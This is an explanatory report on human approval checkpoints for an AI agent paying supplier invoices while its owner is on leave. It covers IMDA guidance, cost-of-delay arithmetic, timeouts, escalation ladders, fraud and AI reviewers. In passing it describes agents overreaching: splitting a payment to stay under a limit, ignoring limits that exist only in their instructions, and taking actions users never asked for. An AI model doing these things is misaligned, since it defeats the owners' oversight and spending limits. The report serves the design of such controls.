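Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI gives unusually specific advice on which actions an agent should not take without a person's approval. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched the framework in January 2026, released version 1.5 on 20 May and updated that version on 5 June. The framework is guidance, so a company does not break the law merely by departing from it.

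IMDA advises organisations to define checkpoints that require human approval, and gives four kinds of example:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data, making a final decision in healthcare or law, or doing something that may create liability;
- irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending communications or making payments;
- unusual behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's normal work or choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median;
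- actions that users have chosen to approve themselves, such as purchases above an amount they set.

A company could let small payments through without a person's approval and still follow IMDA's framework. Read strictly, the second example would send every payment to a person, but IMDA presents these examples as things the checkpoints "can include". IMDA also describes an arrangement in which an agent needs approval only at critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount.

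IMDA's examples specify when a person must give approval, but not which person, so the deputy's approval of a payment would satisfy them just as the owner's would. A company can use IMDA's list to decide where to require approval, but it needs the five grounds above to decide which approvals only the owner may give.

The example of unusual behaviour is particularly useful for writing a grant. A supplier that normally charges 3,000 euros a month might send an invoice for 24,000. That is within the deputy's limit of 25,000, but it needs more attention than eight ordinary invoices. The Chinese technology company Tencent applies a similar idea in its coding assistant, CodeBuddy. According to IMDA, CodeBuddy can prompt for fresh approval of a suspicious command even if a developer has already approved that type of command. In accounts payable, the grant could send any invoice above three times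 a supplier's usual amount to the financial controller.

IMDA also recommends putting limits into the software wherever possible, because an agent may not follow a limit that exists only in its instructions. The Straits Times' *Singapore authorities urge strict limits on AI agent autonomy* reports that three government agencies gave the same advice in a consumer advisory on 6 November, telling people to set permissions in an app's settings and not to rely on chat instructions alone. The approval software therefore has to reject the deputy's approval of a bank change, even if the owner has told the agent to hold those changes for him.

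The advice may change soon. CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026) reports that the government is reviewing its frameworks because agents are becoming more autonomous. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, is developing a system called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime. AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026) says the system would verify an agent's identity and authority before a transaction goes ahead. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) notes that the proposal is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect.

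### Comparing the cost of delay with the cost of a mistake

If none of the five grounds clearly applies to a request, the company can compare what it would lose by waiting for the owner with what it would lose through the deputy's extra mistakes.

Suppose a request could go to the deputy today or wait T days for the owner. Each day of delay costs c. The request has probability b of being bad, meaning fraudulent or wrong, and approving a bad request costs L. The deputy misses a bad request with probability m_d, and the owner with probability m_o.

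If the deputy decides, the expected loss is b × m_d × L. If the company waits, it pays c × T for the delay and still faces an expected loss of b × m_o × L, because the owner can miss things too. Waiting is therefore cheaper when:

**c × T < b × (m_d − m_o) × L**

The left side is the cost of the delay, and the right side is the expected loss the company avoids when the owner decides instead of the deputy.

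The following two cases use invented figures. A request that arrives halfway through the owner's ten working days of leave would wait about five working days for the owner, so T is 5.

| | Routine invoice | Change of bank details |
|---|---|---|
| Daily cost of delay (c) | €30 | €150 |
| Chance that the request is bad (b) | 1% | 2% |
| Difference in miss rates (m_d − m_o) | 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 | 0.3 |
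| Loss if somebody approves a bad request (L) | €4,000 | €400,000 |
| Cost of waiting (c × T) | €150 | €750 |
| Expected loss avoided by waiting | €8 | €2,400 |
| Cheaper choice | Delegate | Wait |

In this example, it makes sense to let the deputy decide even though she misses twice as many bad invoices as the owner. Bad invoices are so rare, and each costs so little, that his better judgement is worth only 8 euros per invoice. With the other figures unchanged, waiting would be cheaper only if the possible loss exceeded 75,000 euros, and the owner may not approve a payment that large himself.

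For the bank details, waiting remains cheaper for up to 16 days, which is longer than his whole leave. The answer would change if fewer than about 0.6% of these requests were bad, or if the company could lose no more than 125,000 euros. The loss limit is useful in practice because a supplier that receives 5,000 euros a year does not need the same treatment as one that receives 400,000, even though both use the same form.

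### What the formula omits

The deputy may also refuse good requests. If the owner can reopen a refusal when he returns, it costs roughly as much as waiting for him would have. Suppose she wrongly refuses an extra one in twenty good invoices. At 150 euros each, that adds about 7 euros to the expected cost of delegating an invoice, bringing it to about 15 euros, compared with 150 for waiting. Wrongful refusals matter more if they cannot be reversed, for example because a supplier gives the company's production slot to another customer.

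Delay rarely costs the same amount every day. Holding an invoice due in 30 days may cost nothing for the first three weeks and then lead to a late fee or a stopped delivery. For such an invoice, the company should replace c × T with its estimate of the total cost of waiting until the owner returns.

The owner's miss rate may also rise with the number of requests that wait for him. If all 600 waited, reviewing them at two minutes each would take him 20 hours. If he hurried, he might do no better than the deputy would have done during the fortnight. If his miss rate rose to hers, the right side of the formula would be zero, and the company would have accepted the delay without getting better decisions.

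The chance of fraud, b, may also change while the owner is away. A fraudster who gets an automatic reply saying that the head of accounts payable is away until the 20th learns when the usual reviewer will be missing. A higher b strengthens the case for waiting, provided the owner is the better reviewer.

An average also doesn't show whether the company could survive a particular loss. A large manufacturer can treat a loss of 400,000 euros as one bad outcome among many, but the same loss might bankrupt a smaller company. The smaller company may reasonably reserve the decision for its owner even if the formula narrowly favours delegation.

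The biggest practical difficulty is estimating the inputs. A company that handles 100 bank changes a year, 2% of them fraudulent, sees two frauds a year. It would need many years to learn how often the deputy misses them compared with the owner, and it can only count the frauds that somebody eventually discovers. Precise-looking results would therefore be misleading. The company should instead check how far an estimate would have to move before the answer changed. It should still delegate the routine invoice even if its estimate of the chance of fraud were wrong by a factor of ten. The answer for the bank change is less secure, since halving both the chance of fraud and the difference in miss rates would reverse it.

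### Does reserving decisions make the owner a bottleneck?

The list of decisions reserved for the owner can grow too long. Adding a decision seems prudent, and the person who adds it is rarely affected by the delay. After a few years, the list may be so long that work stops whenever the owner takes a holiday. IMDA acknowledges that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow becomes impractical at scale.

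Whether this happens depends largely on how many requests wait. If the company reserved 10% of its requests, the share Dayos withholds from its agent, 60 would be waiting when the owner came back. But if only 12 bank changes, four disputed invoices and two permission requests arrived during the fortnight, they would take him three hours at ten minutes each. The company can keep the list short by writing a reason beside each entry and removing entries whose reasons no longer apply. If important decisions regularly pile up, it should permanently authorise a second person to make them, with the same training and access as the owner.

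The owner can also make some decisions before leaving. In another of IMDA's case studies, Terminal 3, a data-privacy company, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each cycle, the human resources director issues a digital credential that defines which employee records the agent may use, which expenses are eligible, and the most it may transfer. That limit is the total of base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those terms. The director therefore does not have to be present for every step. But someone must issue the credential, so payroll would stop if the director were away at the start of a cycle and had no authorised substitute. The case study does not report how well these controls have worked.

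A deputy can sometimes handle the urgent part of a request with a smaller step and leave the rest for the owner. Suppose a supplier reports that its old account has closed and threatens to stop deliveries. The deputy calls the supplier on a number already on file, and the supplier confirms the new account. The grant could then allow one payment of up to 4,000 euros to that account without changing the stored bank details. This limit reduces the largest possible loss from 400,000 euros to 4,000. Even if the call did nothing to reduce the risk, waiting for the owner would avoid an expected loss of only 24 euros, down from 2,400, while the delay would cost 750. If the request is fraudulent, the 4,000 euros may be unrecoverable, but later payments will not automatically go to the new account.

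The company must prevent a series of such steps from adding up to the decision it reserved for the owner. One payment per supplier during the owner's absence is a workable limit. The owner should not treat the payment as proof that the account is genuine, because a fraudster would also accept 4,000 euros without complaint. Some steps commit the company more than they appear to. For example, paying the first instalment under a disputed contract might suggest that the company accepts its terms, so the deputy would need legal advice before using it as a compromise.

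If an invoice is disputed, a colleague other than the deputy should ask the agent to submit the undisputed part, so that the deputy can approve it without having requested it.

### The decisions in accounts payable

Applying the grounds and the cost comparison to the owner's two-week leave gives the following result. "Wait" means that the deputy may not approve the request, though someone with more authority sometimes can.

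| Decision | Treatment | Reason | Limit, or what can happen meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the agent or remove one of its permissions | Delegate | The owner can reverse it, and delay may be dangerous | The deputy tells the controller |
| Pay a routine invoice of about €4,000 | Delegate | Waiting costs €150 and avoids an expected loss of €8 | The ordinary limits of the grant apply |
| Release a payment run | Delegate with limits | The payments may be irreversible, but delay leaves suppliers unpaid | €25,000 per payment and €200,000 per run; larger amounts go to the controller |
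| Pay an invoice far above the supplier's usual amount | Delegate with limits | The request is unusual | The controller decides anything above three times the usual amount |
| Pay the deputy's own expense claim | Delegate with limits | She has a conflict of interest | Only the alternate may approve, if she is independent |
| Pay an invoice that the owner is disputing | Wait | The decision depends on his negotiations with the supplier | A colleague requests payment of the undisputed part |
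| Change a supplier's bank details | Wait | Waiting costs €750 and avoids an expected loss of €2,400 | The deputy telephones the supplier and may approve one payment of up to €4,000 |
| Permanently delete old supplier records | Wait | Nobody can restore them, and delay costs almost nothing | The records stay where they are |
| Give the agent wider permissions | Wait | The agent could escape its existing limits | A colleague copies the documents it needs into a folder it can already read |
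| Extend or widen the deputy's grant | Wait | She would be changing her own authority | The finance director decides if the owner's return is delayed |

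## What happens while a decision waits, or when nobody can be reached?

A request in the accounts-payable queue may be waiting because the company wants a delay, because the deputy is in a meeting, or because the owner is in hospital and nobody has told the finance director. The approval software shows all three the same way, as a request that has gone unanswered for some number of hours, so the company has to decide in advance what happens when the time limit expires.

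### Four things a timeout can do

A timeout can refuse the action, keep holding it, pass it to someone else, or let it go ahead.

Systems described in software vendors' documentation commonly refuse a request that nobody answers. In *Human-in-the-loop AI agent*, a guide from Temporal, whose software runs long-lasting workflows, the sample agent cancels a risky action if nobody answers within five minutes, though developers can change that limit. Gloo, another vendor, rejects unanswered requests after seven days. Even seven days is too short for a decision reserved for the owner, because a request to change bank details that arrives on the second day of his leave would expire before he came back.

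A refusal by timeout also needs its own label in the record, such as "expired without review". Otherwise a supplier may hear that the company rejected its invoice when nobody opened it. Refusing is not always the cautious choice. If the agent has paid a supplier twice and its request to recall the second payment expires, the supplier keeps the money. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a design for running AI agents, handles timeouts with a safe default defined by policy. For most payments the safe default is not to pay, but for a recall it would be to alert somebody else within minutes.

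Holding a request is appropriate for reserved decisions, but the request can be forgotten for months unless someone has a set date to review it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends tracking the age of the approval queue and, if reviewers have more work than they can handle, slowing the system down, pausing low-priority agents or adding reviewers. If the owner is suddenly absent, pausing less urgent work on the first day would be better than letting requests pile up for several days.

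Escalation suits a request that cannot wait and that somebody else has authority to decide. *AutoSwarm* (2026) describes AI agents that wait for replies from one another, but its rules would also work for people. If no reply arrives in time, the responsible agent's superior receives the original objective, the information requested, the name of whoever should have answered, and the available evidence. A missing answer never counts as acceptance.

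Automatic approval is rarer. lvlup-sw's *Approval Flow*, the documentation for a workflow tool, offers it for low-risk decisions, with logging.

### When silence can count as consent

On the invented figures for a routine 4,000-euro invoice, automatic approval is cheaper than waiting for the owner only while few invoices are bad. If 1% are bad and nobody checks them, the expected loss is 40 euros per invoice, while waiting five days for the owner costs 150. But the 1% rate is for invoices that people expect somebody to read. A dishonest supplier who learns that unanswered invoices go through has a reason to send more bad ones, and to send them during the holidays. If the owner catches four bad invoices in five, waiting becomes cheaper once about 4.7% are bad. For a change of bank details, waiting is already clearly better, because the expected loss without any check is 8,000 euros and the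 delay costs 750.

If an invoice is safe enough to pay unread after five days, the company can write a standing rule and pay it on the first day. The delay adds nothing unless somebody looks at the invoice in the meantime. Approving it automatically when the five days run out also leaves a record of an approval that nobody gave.

Silence can reasonably count as consent when a person has agreed to this beforehand, has certainly received the notice, has had time to object, and can reverse the action later. For example, the agent might send the controller a daily list of small corrections between cost accounts and make them after two days if she doesn't object. Silence from an owner on leave would not count, since nobody knows whether he has read the list. Similarly, under contract law in common-law countries, silence is ordinarily not acceptance of an offer, though the parties' earlier dealings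 can make it so.

### Pausing an agent halfway through a task

Suppose the agent matches 90 invoices, marks them as paid in the ledger, and only then asks for approval to release the money. If the deputy takes two days to answer, the ledger will show 90 payments that have not happened, and a supplier who calls will hear that its money is on the way. To prevent this, the agent has to ask for approval before marking the invoices as paid, or mark them "awaiting release" instead.

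An agent that resumes after a pause must not repeat finished work. When Cloudflare's software resumes a paused coding agent, it runs the agent's code again but takes the results of completed calls from a stored log, so only the newly approved call and the steps after it are carried out. Without such a log, an agent might email the same supplier twice. The time limit must also survive a restart, as it does in Temporal's software, or a server failure on Wednesday could erase a Thursday deadline.

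In Pan and Hou's business system, an agent waiting for a decision can continue with other tasks, tell the user about the delay or plan an alternative. Alternatives need a check, because an agent waiting for the controller to approve a 30,000-euro payment might instead propose two payments of 15,000 euros, each within the deputy's limit. The software should link proposals by invoice number so that the smaller payments also go to the controller.

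A pause can also become permanent if two parties wait for each other. For example, the deputy may want to see a reconciliation before she approves a payment run, while the agent has instructions to produce it only after the run. *AutoSwarm* guards against this by checking, before an agent starts waiting, that the recipient can answer without that agent's result.

### Why a late approval needs a fresh check

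A stored snapshot ensures that the agent carries out the request the approver saw, but the facts behind the request may have changed. Suppose the deputy approves an 18,000-euro invoice on Monday for Thursday's payment run. On Tuesday the supplier issues a credit note of 6,000 euros for damaged goods, and on Wednesday a colleague pays the remaining 12,000 by hand. If the agent still pays the approved 18,000 on Thursday, the company will overpay by 18,000 euros.

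*Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from insurance. An agent may approve claims below 5,000 dollars without senior review, and it approves one for 4,800. Before the payment goes out, a new estimate raises the loss to 7,200. The paper proposes storing every fact, rule and authority the approval relied on, cancelling the permission to proceed if any of them changes, and checking again immediately before the action. An unrelated change does not affect the approval. If a figure changes and then changes back, the old approval stays cancelled and the software has to decide again.

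In *Faramesh* (2026), the software records a person's approval, then re-evaluates the action against current conditions before deciding whether to release it. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) also makes each approval valid for one use, so an agent that retries after a network failure cannot use the same approval to pay twice.

The evidence for these designs is thin. Bhadane and colleagues replayed 42 hand-written cases, in 15 of which an approval became invalid after it was given. A version that never rechecked approvals acted on all 15. Their own version held 14 and had to compensate for the other, where the facts changed after the action had left the system. They acknowledge that the comparison favored their version, because they wrote the cases and chose a baseline that could not recheck. Their version also sent more actions to a person, 14 out of 43 instead of 5. Most of the cases contained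 deliberate failures, so the increase in ordinary work would probably be smaller, but during an absence it would fall on a deputy who is already busy.

Checking for too many changes leads to unnecessary cancellations. In a separate test with five cases and many irrelevant events, a version that treated every change as important cancelled five approvals unnecessarily, while the version that tracked only relevant facts cancelled none. For a supplier payment, the relevant facts include the amount, the bank account, any credit note or dispute, and whether somebody has already paid. If these facts are unchanged, the payment can go out without another human decision.

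How long an approval stays valid depends on how close the approved value was to a limit and how quickly the facts change. Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, studied this in five simulated technical systems, including a sensor network. Between 3.4% and 24.7% of approvals that were correct when checked had become wrong eight simulation steps later. The paper proposes estimating how long an approval will last by dividing the remaining margin by the recent rate of change. This method can be applied to invoices, although the error rates cannot. Suppose an invoice in dollars is currently worth 24,400 euros, the deputy's limit is 25,000, and exchange rates have been moving the invoice's value by 150 euros a day. Her approval is good for roughly four days. For an invoice worth 20,000 euros, the estimate would be 33 days.

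In the simulations, this method cut the expiry rate to between 0% and 1.8%. It can fail when there is a sudden jump, so a company should use the estimate to decide which requests to review first, but still recheck every payment at release.

That last check belongs in the payment software. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) tested agents on 66 tasks in which something could change between an agent's check and its action. They rewrote the prompts, monitored the data for changes and merged tools so that the check and the action happened together. With all three measures in place, vulnerabilities in executed runs fell only from 12% to 8%.

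### An escalation ladder for a sudden absence

Suppose the owner has an accident on Tuesday morning, before he has written any grant. At 10:00 the agent proposes the weekly payment run, which must reach the bank by 15:00 on Thursday. Cloudflare's sample code sends a reminder after four hours and escalates to a manager after 24. Here that would work, since the finance director would hear on Wednesday morning with 29 hours to spare. If the agent had proposed the run at 16:00 on Wednesday, however, the same settings would alert her an hour after the bank's deadline. The company should therefore count backwards from the deadline:

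| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 10:00 | The request goes to the owner |
| Tuesday 14:00 | The owner gets a reminder; the deputy gets a copy and tries to find out where he is |
| Wednesday 10:00 | The finance director confirms the absence by calling a number already on file |
| Wednesday 12:00 | She names the deputy; an administrator enters the grant and a colleague checks it |
| Wednesday 16:00 | If the deputy has not opened the request, it goes to the named alternate |
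| Thursday 10:00 | If it is still undecided, it goes to the controller |
| Thursday 15:00 | If nobody has decided, the run does not go out and the agent stops preparing new ones |

Each person on the ladder must already have the authority to decide, because a missed deadline does not create any.

Someone who has opened a request may still need time before they are ready to decide it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends measuring the time until somebody acknowledges a handoff, the time until that person has competent control, and what the agent did during the delay. If the controller acknowledges the run at 10:05 but needs until 16:00 to understand it, the escalation ladder started too late.

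Escalation can also bypass a delegate the owner chose carefully. SAP's *My Work* explains that normal requests go to the delegated approver during an absence, but an escalated request may go to a separately defined "alternate approver", depending on how the administrator set up the workflow.

In accounts payable, escalation could undo the owner's preparations. Suppose he has told his deputy that he is disputing an invoice for a faulty machine. She is slow to answer, so the invoice escalates to an alternate approver, who doesn't know about the dispute and pays it. The owner should attach a note about the dispute to the supplier's file, where any approver will see it. Before he goes on leave, the company should also let a test request expire to see who receives it next.

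### Returning the queue to the owner

When the deputy's grant ends at 18:00 on the second Friday, she should lose the power to approve, and every undecided request should move to the owner in one step. If both names stay on a request, the deputy may refuse it while the owner approves it. An old email can cause the same conflict if its "Approve" button still works on Saturday. Temporal's sample agent accepts a decision only if it carries the identifier of the request now pending. Software with this check can disable the old button by issuing a new identifier when the request moves to the owner.

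Before the owner starts on the queue, the agent should refresh it, because a bank change from the second day may have been withdrawn, or an invoice may have a credit note. He also needs a list of payments that the deputy approved but the bank has not yet made. An approval she gave at 17:50 should normally stand, because she had the authority at the time. But if the finance director ended her grant early over suspicious payments, anything unpaid should wait for a new decision.

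Because an unplanned absence has no return date, the finance director could grant the deputy authority for one week at a time and renew it, so somebody has to check each week whether the arrangement still makes sense. She should also decide whether the owner may approve anything from hospital. If he may, he and the deputy need separate queues. If not, the software should block his approvals until he is back.

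### Emergency authority

Suppose at 16:00 on a Friday during the owner's leave, the company's gas supplier says it will cut off the factory at 18:00 unless it receives 31,000 euros. The deputy can approve only up to 25,000 euros. The controller is on a plane and the finance director does not answer. Emergency authority would let someone act without the normal approval, provided the decision is reviewed afterwards.

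The deputy does not need this power to stop the agent or remove a permission, since her grant already covers both. The finance director should write the emergency power into policy beforehand, so that the deputy does not widen her own powers under pressure. It might look like this:

- The deputy may invoke it only if the controller and finance director have both failed to answer two calls, and the alternate must agree. The agent may never invoke it, because a fraudulent invoice could contain a convincing emergency.
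- It covers one payment of up to 40,000 euros, to a bank account already on file.
- It expires at midnight, whether or not she has used it.
- The software immediately notifies the owner, the controller and the finance director, and she cannot switch the notice off.
- The controller reviews the payment within two working days.

Hospitals have a form of emergency access called "break-glass". A clinician can open the record of a patient she would not normally be allowed to see, usually after entering a reason, and staff check the access later. In the United States, the HIPAA Security Rule requires organisations that hold electronic health records to have a procedure for accessing those records in an emergency. IT departments have emergency changes, in which a small group quickly approves an urgent repair and the team completes some of the paperwork afterwards. Bhadane and colleagues treat privileged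 access to an agent's systems as break-glass access that the software must log.

Emergency powers need stricter terms for payments than for medical records. A patient may die while a doctor waits for a record, so it makes sense to let the doctor open it immediately and review the access afterwards. In accounts payable, a sudden deadline is also a common sign of fraud. The emergency power may therefore let the deputy exceed the approval limit, but it should not let them skip the check on the bank account. If the gas supplier also asks for payment to a new account, the deputy should not use the power at all.

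Reviewers should ask whether the emergency was real and whether better cover would have prevented it. If the company uses the power every month, the deputy's limit is probably too low or the controller too hard to reach.

### Approving an act after it was done

If the company had no such policy and the deputy paid the gas supplier anyway, the finance director could still approve the payment afterwards. Under the common law of agency, this is called ratification. It generally gives an unauthorised act the same effect as if the person had been authorised from the start.

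Ratification has limits, which differ between countries. The person ratifying must normally know the important facts and accept the whole transaction, not only the favourable parts. Ratification may also come too late if it would be unfair to people who relied on the earlier position. Courts can sometimes infer ratification from conduct, so a finance director who disagrees with a purchase should say so promptly rather than just keep the goods.

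Within the company, nobody should ratify what they could not have approved. The owner could ratify the 31,000-euro payment, but an 80,000-euro payment would need the controller. The record must show that the payment came first, on Friday at 16:20, and the approval followed on Monday at 09:00. Ratification settles the company's position with the supplier, but the company still needs to examine why the deputy exceeded her limit. It also does not recover money that has gone to a fraudster.

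### Fraud that exploits an absence

In business email compromise, a fraudster imitates or takes over a business email account to obtain a payment. *Business E-mail Compromise*, a 2016 public warning from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, reports that fraudulent emails had coincided with the travel dates of the executives whose addresses they imitated. Some victims had first received emails asking about those dates. *BEC Best Practices* (2023), a bank's guide for its customers, explains that these trips attract fraudsters because a travelling chief executive or finance chief is hard to reach for confirmation.

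The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 24,768 complaints of business email compromise in 2025, with losses of $3.05 billion, or about $123,000 per complaint. It does not separately count cases involving an absent executive, so the size of that risk is unknown. The 135 complaints that mentioned AI accounted for $30.3 million, about 1% of the losses. The true share may be higher, because a victim often cannot tell whether AI wrote an email or imitated a voice.

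On the sixth day of the owner's leave, the deputy might receive an email in his name: "Boarding now, can't talk. Please approve the new bank details today." She isn't authorized to approve bank changes, so the software will reject her approval even if she believes the email is real. The agent also shouldn't treat the email as the owner's approval, because approvals count only if they come through the approval application.

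If the request might be genuine, the deputy should confirm it through a separate channel the company already knew about. IC3 advises using previously known telephone numbers, never the number in the request. IC3's 2024 update, *Business Email Compromise*, also recommends a secondary channel for any change to account information. The deputy should make the call herself, because the FBI warns that criminals can clone a voice to request a payment. *BEC Best Practices* suggests that frequent travellers agree on a code and keep it off the company's network, where an intruder could find it.

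If the owner does not answer, the deputy has confirmed nothing, so the request waits. She can call the supplier on its old number to check the new account, but she still won't know whether the owner sent the email. The finance director needs to be just as cautious when she hears that the owner is in hospital, since a fraudster could invent an accident to get a different delegate appointed.

The owner's automatic reply should give outsiders as little information as possible. IC3 advises care with out-of-office details and job descriptions. The reply should give suppliers a shared address for accounts payable and leave out the owner's return date and deputy's name.

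These precautions are official advice, and IC3 does not report how many frauds they prevent. Confirming a payment did help in one case. In April 2025 a city government in Oregon sent more than 6 million dollars to a fraudulent account. The receiving bank had already frozen that account over an earlier fraud, so it asked the city's bank whether the instructions were genuine. They were not, and the city's bank recalled the payment.

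Most victims cannot count on such a coincidence. In 2025, the FBI's recovery team took up 3,900 cases involving several types of fraud and froze 58% of the money at stake. The FBI tells victims to contact their bank immediately, so the deputy's grant should let her request a recall without waiting for anyone's approval. The bank should have her name on file before the owner leaves.

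## Can rules written in advance or an AI reviewer replace the absent owner?

The deputy still faces 60 requests a day. To settle some of them without her, the owner can write standing rules before he leaves, or the company can install an AI reviewer. Either could handle a routine invoice, but neither can supply the owner's judgement on a case he did not foresee, and both leave some requests for a person to decide.

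### Where they sit between a proposal and its execution

Developers have documented these checks most fully for coding agents, which write software and run commands on a programmer's computer. Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, has a setting called auto mode in which an AI reviewer replaces most requests for the programmer's approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the order of the checks:

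1. The software compares the action with a fixed list of harmless operations, such as reading a file, and with the programmer's own standing rules. If one of them allows the action, it runs at once.
2. Edits to files inside the current project also run at once, because the programmer can inspect and undo them later.
3. Everything else goes to the AI reviewer, which allows or blocks it before it runs.

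When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, it has to stop and ask the programmer. If it is running unattended, the software ends the process instead.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer where it can do little damage. It needs approval only to reach outside the sandbox, for example to contact a website. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains how a second agent can give that approval instead of the user, and calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". Similarly, an AI reviewer in accounts payable should not be able to approve larger payments than the owner can.

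*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how often agent actions need review inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no review. The AI reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After those refusals, the agent found a safer alternative four times and stopped to ask the user three times. Such questions are rare, but an agent whose owner is on a two-week holiday would be stuck at the first one unless somebody else could answer it.

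Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a tool for building business agents, puts AI decisions into an ordinary chain of approvals. In the example from Microsoft's *Multistage and AI approvals in agent flows (preview)*, an AI stage screens every expense claim. If it approves a claim of up to 5,000 dollars, the claim is paid without human review. Larger claims continue to a manager, a second AI check and the finance team.

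By default, a claim that the AI stage cannot decide moves to the next step. If that step checks only the amount, a small claim might be approved even though the AI stage could not judge it. A company should test the chain with an ambiguous claim before relying on it. It should also check its balance of prepaid credits for the AI stage, since the whole approval stalls if they run out, and an owner on leave would not notice.

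### How standing rules become too broad

A standing rule for small invoices needs tight limits. The owner might allow the agent to pay invoices of up to 500 euros each, and 5,000 euros a week in total, if they match an order and a delivery note and the payment goes to a bank account already on file. The rule should expire when he returns, and the deputy should be able to suspend it if something looks wrong.

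People often write much looser rules. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), by June 2026 about half of the active users of its command-line tool had written their own rule allowing certain commands. Many of these rules let the agent run practically anything. Trębacz and colleagues found a sizable minority of OpenAI staff who allowed every command beginning with "python". This rule is broader than it sounds, because Python is a programming language that an agent can use to delete files or send them to a stranger. In accounts payable, "allow routine supplier maintenance" would be a similar mistake if the software classes changes of bank details as routine maintenance. Anthropic's auto mode sets aside the broadest rules because they would let dangerous commands skip the AI reviewer.

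### An experiment with rules that users wrote themselves

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether ordinary users are better protected if they set rules in advance. The 113 participants were American adults who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised an AI assistant through the same simulated day of 18 actions, covering email, a trip to the airport and the evening afterwards. The user's requests called for 11 actions. The other seven went beyond those requests and included buying a 25-dollar lounge pass, reading the user's bank transactions and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

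One group approved or refused every action. In a second group, an AI model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the participant. Before the day began, the third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

| | Approval of every action | AI review first | User-written rules |
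|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Excessive actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval prompts per participant | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Excessive actions approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

After adjustment for the action and the order of presentation, the rules group blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved everything (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The rules group also blocked 14.5 points less than the AI review group (3.2 to 25.8), but that difference was not statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rules did not reliably save time either.

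The 35 participants in this group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. They faced 245 excessive actions in total. "Never" rules stopped 31, "allow" rules let 15 run, and "ask" rules sent 199 back to the participants, who approved 133. Participants had therefore approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that ran.

The most telling category is reading private information, because every such action in the simulated day was excessive. Choosing "never" would have blocked nothing these participants needed, but 23 of 35 chose "ask", 10 chose "never" and two chose "allow". Choosing "ask" was reasonable, since they could not know which requests would come. But 15 of the 23 who later saw the request to read their bank transactions approved it.

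People who wrote rules approved more of what they saw, but their 66.8% approval rate is hard to compare with the other groups' rates. Their own rules decided which actions reached them, so the prompts left out actions that some of them had already forbidden. This can't explain the whole result, because the group with rules let about 60% of all its excessive actions run, compared with about 40% in the group without rules. Writing the rules may have made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk, but this can't be tested with Yan's data.

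The study has other limits. No participant was absent, the actions were scripted, and nobody could lose money. The designs differed in several ways at once, so the result does not isolate the effect of writing rules. Yan added 19 people to the group with rules after random assignment had ended, although the first 94 participants alone show a similar gap of 25.0 points compared with approval of every action. The AI model could only allow an action or pass it to a person, and it passed on all seven excessive actions, so the experiment does not show how an AI reviewer would do by itself.

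### Why "ask" is no answer during an absence

An "ask" rule postpones the decision, so it is useful only if someone is available to make it. If the rule names no one else, a request made during the owner's leave waits in his queue for two weeks or expires. If the rule forwards the request to the deputy, it saves her no work.

The rules account for only part of the fall from 18 prompts to 10.9 in Yan's experiment, because five of the 18 actions fell outside all four categories and ran without a prompt. Participants still had to decide 10.9 of the 13 actions that the rules covered, or 84%. In accounts payable, every payment involves spending money, so no group of requests would fall outside the rules. If the owner relied on "ask" as heavily as these participants, about 50 of the 60 daily requests would still need a person.

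Before leaving, the owner should replace each "ask" rule with one that works without him. The rule for small matched invoices could become "allow" with a limit, and the rule for deleting supplier records could become "never" until he returns. Where he wants someone to judge the individual case, the rule should name the deputy. Yan suggests rules that distinguish by recipient, amount or purpose. These would help here, because a department that pays invoices can't use a rule like "never spend money". Even in the experiment, "never" rules blocked 11 actions that the users had asked for.

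The same problem can arise with a feature that Microsoft was developing in September 2026. *Enabling makers to require human approval for tool calls* (Microsoft, 2026) describes a switch that makes an agent pause before it uses a particular tool, such as one that processes payments. The approval request appears in the channel where people use the agent, such as Microsoft Teams. A company using the agent still has to make sure that everyone who sees the request is authorized to approve it, and that at least one of them is not on holiday.

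A plain-language rule also depends on the software recognising which actions the rule covers. Yan built a tool that uses a language model to sort an agent's functions into categories from their names and descriptions. Under a "never" rule, the tool failed to stop 14% of the functions in the forbidden category and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. When it sorted ten difficult functions repeatedly, it gave five of them action labels that varied between runs. For payments, a company can avoid much of this problem by writing rules about fields in its accounting system, such as the amount and the account number, which ordinary software can check exactly.

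### How often AI reviewers are wrong

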